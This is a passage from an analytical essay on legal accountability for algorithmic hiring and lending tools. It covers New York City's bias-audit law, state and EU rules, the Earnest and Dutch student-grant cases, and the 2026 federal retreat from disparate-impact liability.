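The employer would publish the first row. In *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (2023), Filippi and colleagues tested the measure on invented and real recruitment data and found that it can underestimate bias because it ignores how scores differ away from the median.

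### Which data and which people count

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning results from the tool's actual use, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on an audit of other employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead and must explain how it was made. The rule doesn't define significance or require a p-value.

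The law does not cover age or disability, so a compliant audit would not help the older applicants suing Workday. The auditor may also omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give the group's size, its selection or scoring rate and the reason for the omission. In the department's first example, Native American women have the lowest ratio (0.79). They are 0.7% of the applicants, and the tool selected 7 of the 17. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90, which is a sensible reason for the exception. But the exception also means that a tool could treat a small group badly for years without any published ratio showing it.

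People of unknown race or sex are a bigger problem. The auditor must report how many there are but leaves them out of the calculations. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues work out how much they could matter in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). If x people have no recorded group, and all of them might belong to the group in question, its true selection rate lies between these limits:

selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

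The department's first example has 250 unknown applicants. If all of them were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 170 ÷ 640, or 26.6%, and the ratio would be 0.51 instead of 0.84. If it had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Neither extreme is likely, but with 250 applicants unknown, the true ratio could easily be below four-fifths.

### What employers published

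In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students pose as job seekers and look for the audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), they report that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about the tool. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. These counts don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer can decide that the law doesn't cover its software. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

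Only 9 of the 386 ratios in those audits were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The results differ partly because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. A full audit contains about 23 ratios (2 for sex, 7 for race and 14 for combinations). If each independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 41% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio in an audit is therefore weak evidence of bias, particularly if the group is small. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women as a whole.

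Unfavourable results may also go unpublished. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, some of whom thought that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

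In Gerchick's collection, 83% of the audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the auditors disclosed the number of such applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That share would be 28% if those applicants resembled the others in race and sex.

### How the city enforced the law

Local Law 144 sets fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but only for breaches such as a missing audit or notice. The law sets no minimum impact ratio. Discrimination claims go to the city's Commission on Human Rights, the EEOC or the courts. A claimant there can cite a published ratio but must still meet the usual requirements for a discrimination claim.

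The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

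Those calls matter because the department waits for complaints. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows it to look for violations itself, though Wright and colleagues believed it had no power to do so. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It declined to start searching for violations without a complaint, citing its limited resources. Rejected applicants can rarely complain about a missing audit because they don't know whether the employer used a tool that needed one.

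### California, New Jersey and Colorado

California requires employers to keep employment records, including data from automated-decision systems, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The rules took effect on 1 October 2025 and do not require an audit or a published ratio. They may still help claimants more than rules that do, because the data include the system's inputs and outputs. An expert who obtains them in a lawsuit can calculate selection rates for the employer's own applicants at the cut-off it actually used.

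California's employment discrimination rules define adverse impact as a "substantial disparity" without giving a number. They also make relevant any "evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). A court may consider the tests' quality, effectiveness, recency, scope and results, and the employer's response to them. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues write in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* that testing is neither necessary nor sufficient for a defence, and that the drafters dropped a proposal to make employers prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

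New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules on disparate impact (N.J.A.C. 13:16) in December 2025. They cover employment, housing and credit, and apply to automated tools. The rules set out how to prove a case under the state's Law Against Discrimination, which depends partly on whether the practice serves a substantial and legitimate interest and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. They don't require companies to publish tests, so they mainly affect what happens after someone complains.

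Colorado's rules for insurers come closest to requiring regular testing. Under Regulation 10-1-1, life insurers that use outside consumer data or predictive models must document how they test for unfair discrimination, what they find and what they do about it. The state extended the regulation to car and health insurers in October 2025. A September 2023 draft went further, proposing exact thresholds for life insurance. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, control for factors such as age and policy size, and investigate its variables if it found a statistically significant gap in approval rates of at least five percentage points. Approval rates of 90% and 84% would meet that threshold, although their ratio of 0.93 would satisfy the four-fifths rule. Prompting further investigation is probably the best use for any fixed threshold.

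Colorado's broader AI statute of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law on notices, explanations and human review.

| Rule | What a company must measure or keep | Role in a discrimination case | Status in December 2026 |
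|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by sex and race, every year | None specified | In force |
| California employment regulations | Automated-decision data for four years | Testing, or its absence, is relevant | In force |
| New Jersey disparate-impact rules | No routine test | Set out what each side must prove | In force |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Insurers' tests and responses | Mainly for the insurance regulator | In force |
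| Colorado AI law | Records of covered decisions; no annual impact assessment | Leaves existing discrimination law in place | Begins 1 January 2027 |

### What Massachusetts required of Earnest

A regulator can also require a single company to test its models. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used a model to decide whose loans to refinance and on what terms. One input was the "cohort default rate", the share of borrowers from an applicant's college who had defaulted on their loans. The attorney general alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. The company had also automatically rejected noncitizens without a green card.

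Using a college's default rate could lower the approval rate for Black applicants relative to white applicants. Suppose a model approves 80% of applicants from low-default colleges and 60% of those from high-default colleges. If 20% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants attended high-default colleges, the approval rates are 76% and 70%. These numbers are invented, as the attorney general's announcement gave no approval rates. The ratio of the two rates is 0.92, so a lender that checked only the four-fifths rule would find no problem, even though the model penalised applicants for other people's defaults.

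Under the settlement, Earnest had to stop using both the default rate and the automatic rejection, adopt written policies for its models, test them for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the disparity was large enough or whether the default rate predicted repayment well enough to justify it. Such settlements are common. Chien and colleagues found 15 American legal actions over algorithmic discrimination up to May 2025, and several of the best known, including those against Meta, SafeRent and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, also ended in settlements.

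### Records under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires testing but does not specify a ratio. Under Article 10, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people customers will use the system on. The provider must also write technical documentation that covers possible discriminatory effects and includes dated, signed test reports, and keep it for ten years. These duties will start to apply to hiring and credit systems in December 2027.

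A rejected applicant has no right under the Act to see any of this. She can ask for an explanation of the system's role in her own case, but the test reports go to regulators. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which may include equality bodies, obtain the documentation when their work requires it. If the documentation is not enough to show whether discrimination occurred, they can ask the authority that supervises the AI market to have the system tested. Two EU directives that member states had to implement by June 2026 also give equality bodies powers to investigate and to take part in court cases. Complaining to an equality body may therefore be a claimant's most practical way to get the tests examined.

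The documentation is still limited as evidence because it mostly describes the system as the provider tested it, whereas a claimant needs to know how one employer's applicants fared. The Act requires employers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, so an employer may lawfully have deleted them by the time a claimant learns that software screened her.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

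Investigators can sometimes obtain outcome figures that claimants cannot. In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. DUO, the agency that pays the grant, used a risk score to choose which students to check for fraud, and checked about 21,500 between 2013 and 2022. The score was higher for students who were younger, took vocational courses or lived close to their parents, and it did not use ethnicity.

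In June 2023, journalists reported that 97% of 376 students whom lawyers had helped to challenge fraud findings had a migration background. This figure was not a selection rate, because it left out students who were never checked and those who never hired a lawyer. Statistics Netherlands later provided the missing comparison, because it could link its data on residents' origins to DUO's files. It supplied group totals, so the researchers did not need to see any student's origin. They found that students with a non-European migration background were overrepresented both in the high-risk categories and among those checked.

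The education minister apologised in March 2024. That November, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the algorithm was discriminatory and unlawful because DUO could not properly justify the distinctions it drew. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. The same analysis requires such population records, which many European governments have, and a court or equality body could ask for the same kind of linkage.

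### Whether a clean audit should protect a company

Employers have a reasonable argument for some protection, because punishing companies that look for bias will discourage others from looking. A company that publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives claimants their first piece of evidence. If it publishes nothing, it risks a fine of at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation in New York, which may cost less than a class action.

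A draft bill before the California Legislature in 2019–20 would have given employers a presumption in their favour. A claimant could have rebutted it only with clear and convincing evidence that the employer had reason to expect the disparity. Colorado's original AI statute would also have presumed that companies complying with its requirements had taken reasonable care.

A company has a lot of control over whether its audit finds a disparity. It can choose the data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used randomly generated scores and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. Random scores show nothing about the tool, since the groups will differ only by chance. An auditor can also choose a stage of the process at which the groups do equally well. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that Local Law 144 doesn't specify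 whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

At Barcelona's public employment agency, the impact ratio depended on which stage of hiring was measured. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that women were 51.5% of the people registered there and 49.8% of those hired, which works out to an impact ratio of about 0.93. But at the shortlisting stage, the ratio was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs, which an audit of the whole process would have missed.

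Pooling employers' data can hide one company's disparity, just as pooling hid disparities in individual positions in the pymetrics data. If nine employers select men and women at equal rates and a tenth employer of the same size has a ratio of 0.50, their combined ratio can still be 0.94, and the tenth employer can lawfully post it. Some employers may have posted pooled results like this without meaning to hide anything. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits posted by different companies, apparently because the audits used the same data, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit.

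The third weakness is the auditor's independence. New York bars auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but it lets the company under audit choose and pay the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns audits of the most advanced AI developers, warns that an auditor may believe that future work depends on favourable findings. One New York auditor labelled tools as having "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick's team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything. There may also not yet be enough credible auditors for employers to hire, a lawyer told Bloomberg Government (*California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits*).

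A court should therefore give an audit weight only for what it measured. An audit is strong evidence about the groups it covers if it tested the version of the tool the employer used, on the employer's own applicants and at the employer's actual cut-off. An audit that pools data from several employers and uses the median score as the cut-off is weak evidence about any one of them, and an audit of race and sex is no evidence about age. California's list of questions fits this approach better than a presumption because it also covers what the employer did after a bad result. Legislators who want to reward testing could reduce the penalties for companies that find a disparity, publish it and promptly fix it, without taking away the claims of people the tool had already rejected.

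## Whether a statistical disparity can create liability or only suggest intent

Rewarding companies that find and fix disparities makes sense only if leaving a disparity alone can be unlawful. The US government now argues that leaving one alone is usually lawful, because courts have given statistics too large a role in discrimination cases since *Griggs*.

A statistical disparity can create liability even if no one intended to discriminate. If an employer's software passes 40% of men and 28% of women, the employer must justify using it. In a claim of intentional discrimination, the same disparity matters only as far as it makes intent likely.

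A statistical disparity can be strong evidence of a discriminatory effect without being strong evidence of intent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 employers intend to exclude women, and 45 of those 50 have an impact ratio below 0.8. Of the other 950 employers, 285 also have a ratio below 0.8, for innocent reasons. All 330 employers with a low ratio have a disparity, but only 45 of them (14%) intended it.

### The Justice Department's argument

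The fullest case for treating disparities only as clues is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). This office of the Justice Department advises the rest of the government on the law, and it issued the opinion on 9 June at the request of the EEOC's chair. It reasons as follows:

1. Nearly every job requirement or hiring process has a disparate impact on some protected group.
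2. If employers can be liable for these disparities, they will protect themselves by balancing their numbers by race.
3. The Constitution almost always forbids the government to discriminate by race, so the government may not push employers into doing it either.
4. Courts should therefore read Title VII as forbidding only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

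The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates did best because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself discrimination, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a lawsuit. Justice Scalia, writing only for himself, warned that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law was constitutional. He suggested that the law might survive as a tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, and the Department adopts that idea.

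For the fourth step, the Department relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court decision about the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended section 2 of that Act to forbid certain discriminatory results in elections, and courts had read it broadly for decades. The justices held that section 2 imposes liability only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". The Department reasons that if a law that forbids discriminatory results can be read this way to avoid a conflict with the Constitution, Title VII can be too.

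### The three corrections

The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that Title VII is constitutional only if courts apply three limits together:

| Point in dispute | Usual reading of Title VII | The Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Business necessity | The employer proves that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful, and courts presume that tests and qualifications are job related |
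| Causation | The claimant links a specific practice to the disparity | She must also allege facts showing this link in her complaint, and outside factors or the employer's other practices don't count |
| Less discriminatory alternative | The claimant shows a practice that serves the employer's legitimate needs with less disparity | She proves that it works just as well, counting cost, and the employer wins if this is reasonably debatable |

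The first correction makes the largest difference. The Department presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job related. Duke Power imposed both kinds of requirement and lost *Griggs*, the founding disparate impact case. Under the Department's standard, the company would probably win with the same explanation it gave then, that the requirements would generally improve its workforce.

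The second correction is partly existing law. In *Mandala*, a court dismissed the plaintiffs' complaint because it relied on statistics for the wrong population. The Department's emphasis on outside factors would go further. An employer whose software marks down applicants for employment gaps could blame the disparity on outside causes before the claimant had seen any data.

The third correction concerns how a disparity could reveal intent. An employer may well want the disparity if it refuses an alternative that would reduce it, work equally well and cost no more. In the example of 1,000 employers, suppose 80% of those that intended to exclude women would refuse such an alternative, as would 5% of the others. Intentional discriminators would then make up 72% of the low-ratio employers that refused, compared with 14% of all low-ratio employers.

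This logic is sound, but the required proof is hard to produce. If 70% of the people a model selects do the job well, an expert would need to follow about 26,000 hires under each model to show that an alternative is no more than one percentage point worse (for an 80% chance of success at a one-sided 5% threshold). Testing both models on the same past employees would take fewer people, but the claimant would need the company's data. With the usual amount of evidence, the employer will nearly always be able to dispute that the models perform equally well, and will win.

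### Do the premises hold?

On 1 July 2026, a group of former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a rebuttal. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises it.

The Department's claim that disparities are everywhere is close to true if any difference for any group counts. It is much less true of the differences that courts act on, which must at least be statistically significant. About half of the published New York audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But the pymetrics study found adverse impact against Black applicants in only about 11% of positions after correcting for chance. That vendor had tried to remove bias, though, so an ordinary test might do worse.

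The Department argues that liability produces quotas by pushing employers to decide by race. The former leaders object that it offers no evidence that employers feel this pressure. The defence of business necessity should also remove much of it, since an employer whose test measures ability to do the job can keep using the test even if results differ by race. The Department replies that this defence is too expensive to prove. The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study of whether a test predicts job performance. An employer may not know whether it needs a study until it has analysed its results by race.

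A small employer might find it cheaper to hire by quota than to pay for such a study. That is a good argument for simpler guidelines but a weaker one for ending disparate impact liability, because quotas also carry legal risk. Title VII claimants can win compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact, though back pay for a large class can still be expensive. The Supreme Court also confirmed in 2025 that majority-group members who allege intentional discrimination don't have to meet a higher standard of proof.

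Critics of the argument that changing a neutral rule is discrimination say that an employer can replace a test without classifying anyone by race. If it replaces a diploma requirement with a skills test, every applicant takes the same test. The majority in *Ricci* said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Retraining a model before it scores anyone looks more like designing a test this way than like throwing out the results of firefighters who had already passed.

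The Department replies that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites Justice Alito's dissent in the Virginia school admissions case, which is weak authority, although a majority could adopt the idea in the pending Maryland case. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the Department's own third correction, which still makes an employer liable for refusing an alternative that would reduce a disparity. If adopting an alternative for that reason were always unlawful, the employer would break the law either way. The Department could answer that adopting the alternative is lawful where refusing it would indicate likely discrimination, but that principle is much narrower than its original one.

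The weakest step in the argument is the claim that Title VII can be read as a law about intent. In *Griggs*, the lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, and the Supreme Court imposed liability anyway. The Department points out that the lower courts' finding was controversial, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its tests on the day the Act took effect. Those facts are suspicious, but the justices did not rely on them to infer a motive. They wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

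Congress then wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. One stated purpose of the 1991 Act was to codify business necessity as the Supreme Court had explained it before *Wards Cove*. The Department nonetheless says that Congress was only acquiescing in *Griggs*, and that it overrode *Wards Cove* only on which side must persuade the court about business necessity. Even *Wards Cove* required a practice to serve the employer's goals "in a significant way", so "convenient" or "helpful" is a lower standard than the one Congress rejected as too low.

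The statute requires courts to assess alternatives under the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. The Department nevertheless cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective, taking its cost into account. The Department can reply that the passage it cites quotes an opinion from 1988, before the cutoff, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion.

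The former leaders also cite Title VII's original text, which forbids practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. The Department emphasises the words "because of" race or sex. Both phrases appear in the same provision, so neither alone settles whether a disparity can create liability. The 1991 rule on damages is clearer because it expressly distinguishes intentional discrimination from a practice that is unlawful because of its disparate impact.

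*Callais* may be more relevant than the former leaders think. They consider it irrelevant because it arose from intentional, race-based redistricting, but it shows that the current justices will read a law about results narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem, even after decades of broader rulings. Title VII leaves less room for a new interpretation, though, because it spells out the employer's defence and each side's burden in much more detail.

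### Software without a motive

A scoring model has no motive, and an employer that rents one may not know what the model has learned. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons nobody can adequately explain. In her view, the question under Title VII for every screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Answering that question does not require finding a motive.

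Under the Department's reading, a claimant could still win if the software had no plausible connection to the job, but few vendors' products would fail that test. If a model's scores have a correlation of 0.1 with job performance, they explain only 1% of the variation in performance, yet an employer could plausibly call them helpful.

She could also win if the company had refused an equally good alternative. This argument is more promising for software than for a written exam, because developers can often train several models that predict about equally well but select different people. A company that compared two such models and chose the one with more unequal results for no good reason would find that choice hard to defend. But a company that never compared models would not have refused an alternative, so the Department's reading would give employers a reason not to compare them. Bloomberg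 Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing.

Disparate-treatment claims based on name-swap tests would also remain, but those tests would not flag a model like the earlier one that accepted anyone with an internship. Under the usual reading, the employer would have to prove that internships matter for the job, whereas a court would presume that they do under the Department's reading.

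### What federal agencies have changed

The opinion carries out a policy that President Trump set in April 2025. His Executive Order 14281 calls for eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

Federal agencies have removed the disparate-impact standard from many of their rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims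 (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

The Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the Fair Housing Act, proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulation and leave the standard to the courts. Deleting it would remove a shared federal test, but plaintiffs could still sue over disparate impact because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Act itself allows such claims.

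The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. Ogletree Deakins reports that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review, but the EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC has said that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. One of those agencies, the Office of Personnel Management, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules on 31 July. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis expects the removal to have limited effect on private employers.

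The rescission would hurt claimants less than it may seem, because the four-fifths rule never bound the courts, which take their significance tests from case law. Employers would lose an official description of how to show that an employment test is job related, but Title VII would still require them to show it.

At the end of June, the EEOC also rescinded its guidelines on affirmative action. Employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Title VII provides that defence for reliance on the EEOC's own written opinions, so an employer that stops checking its software because of the Justice Department's opinion may not have it.

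### The credit rule and the lawsuits against it

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact in lending since 1977 under the name "effects test". The CFPB has amended it to state that the Act does not provide for that test. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

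Unlike the Justice Department's argument, the CFPB's rests mainly on the wording of the Act. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court looked for language about the consequences of actions, and found it in the laws on employment, age discrimination and housing. The Act simply forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. A 1976 Senate report, however, said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and should use *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB considers that history insufficient without matching words in the statute. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the rule.

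The CFPB kept one exception, under which a neutral criterion is still unlawful if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy intended to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. Under the new federal rule, an input like Earnest's college default rate would be unlawful if the lender had chosen it to exclude Black applicants. If the lender had chosen it only to predict repayment, the disparity would not make it unlawful, even if it predicted poorly.

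Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The plaintiffs in the first, in Washington, include the National Fair Housing Alliance and SolasAI, which sells software for finding bias in credit models. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they argue that "on the basis of" is the same effects-based language that the Supreme Court used in *Griggs*. This argument is weak, because the phrase in *Griggs* came from the justices' description of Title VII's aim. The plaintiffs' argument from the credit law's history is more persuasive. They say that Congress deleted draft wording that pointed only to intentional discrimination, and later twice refused to narrow the law in that way.

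The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Neither case appears to have produced a ruling yet.

Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the lower courts in Washington will allow disparate-impact claims if they reach the question, but that such claims would face "strong headwinds" at the Supreme Court. The courts may never reach the question, because the first group of plaintiffs also argues that the CFPB allowed too little time for comments and that its acting director holds office unlawfully. A win on either ground could overturn the rule without settling what the Act means.

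Borrowers could be worse off even if a court strikes down the rule, because the Act protects lenders that followed an official CFPB rule in good faith before it was struck down. Lenders will probably claim that protection for decisions they make now. Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, but people refused a car loan or a credit card have no comparable federal alternative and may depend on state law.

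### What private claimants can still do

Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law. Title VII has not changed, *Griggs* still binds the lower courts, and a worker can still sue. She must first file a complaint with the EEOC, but if the agency declines to pursue it, she can go to court once she has its notice. The greater loss is the EEOC's help in getting evidence, because the agency, unlike a rejected applicant, can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins.

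States can fill part of this gap. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026). The same month, Romero reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026) that the lenders' association is challenging the state's rule, arguing that it pushes members towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The Justice Department makes a similar argument, and if federal judges accept it, state law may protect claimants less than it now seems to.

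### Whether job applicants can bring age claims

The Office of Legal Counsel expressly leaves age claims out of its opinion, because age classifications receive less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones. The threat to the older applicants suing Workday comes instead from the wording of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act.

The disparate-impact provision of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of age. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), the federal appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago held that this provision protects employees but not outside applicants. Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, had applied for a job that limited applicants to three to seven years of experience. The Chicago court relied partly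 on the fact that Congress amended Title VII's matching provision in 1972 to mention applicants but did not make the same change to the age law.

The argument for applicants starts with the words "any individual", which are broader than "employees". *Griggs* also supports it, because the Supreme Court discussed hiring in that case a year before Congress added applicants to Title VII. The narrower reading also has the odd result that a 58-year-old employee seeking a transfer could challenge a cap on experience, but a 58-year-old outsider competing for the same job could not.

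Judge Lin sided with the applicants in *Mobley* in March 2026. The Atlanta and Chicago rulings do not bind her court in California, but a higher court could follow them and end the collective's federal claim. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

Even if applicants can sue, employers can defend against age claims more easily than race or sex claims. An employer wins if it proves that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it does not have to show that it lacked a less discriminatory way to reach its goal. A vendor could argue that a model trained on job performance meets that standard, although the plaintiffs could reply that a factor such as career length is merely a proxy for age.

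### Intent in EU and UK law

European courts have no comparable dispute because indirect discrimination does not require intent, as the European Court of Human Rights said in *D.H.*, the case about Roma pupils in special schools. In *Essop*, the Home Office had to justify its promotion exam even though nobody suggested that the department wanted minority candidates to fail.

The justification is also harder to prove in the EU than under the Justice Department's reading. A model whose scores are barely related to job performance might count as "helpful" in the United States, but an EU employer would struggle to show that it was necessary if another model predicted performance just as well with less disparity.

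EU law limits quotas directly. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice struck down a rule in the German city of Bremen that automatically preferred equally qualified women for jobs in which they were underrepresented. An employer in the EU can therefore be liable both for an unjustified disparity and for removing one by automatic preference. The US Justice Department sees a conflict between these two prohibitions, but European employers have been subject to both for decades.

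Intent still affects the remedy for indirect discrimination in Britain. If an employment tribunal finds that the employer did not intend to discriminate, it must consider making a declaration or a recommendation before it awards compensation. A claimant rejected by a badly designed model would still win her case, but she might receive less money.
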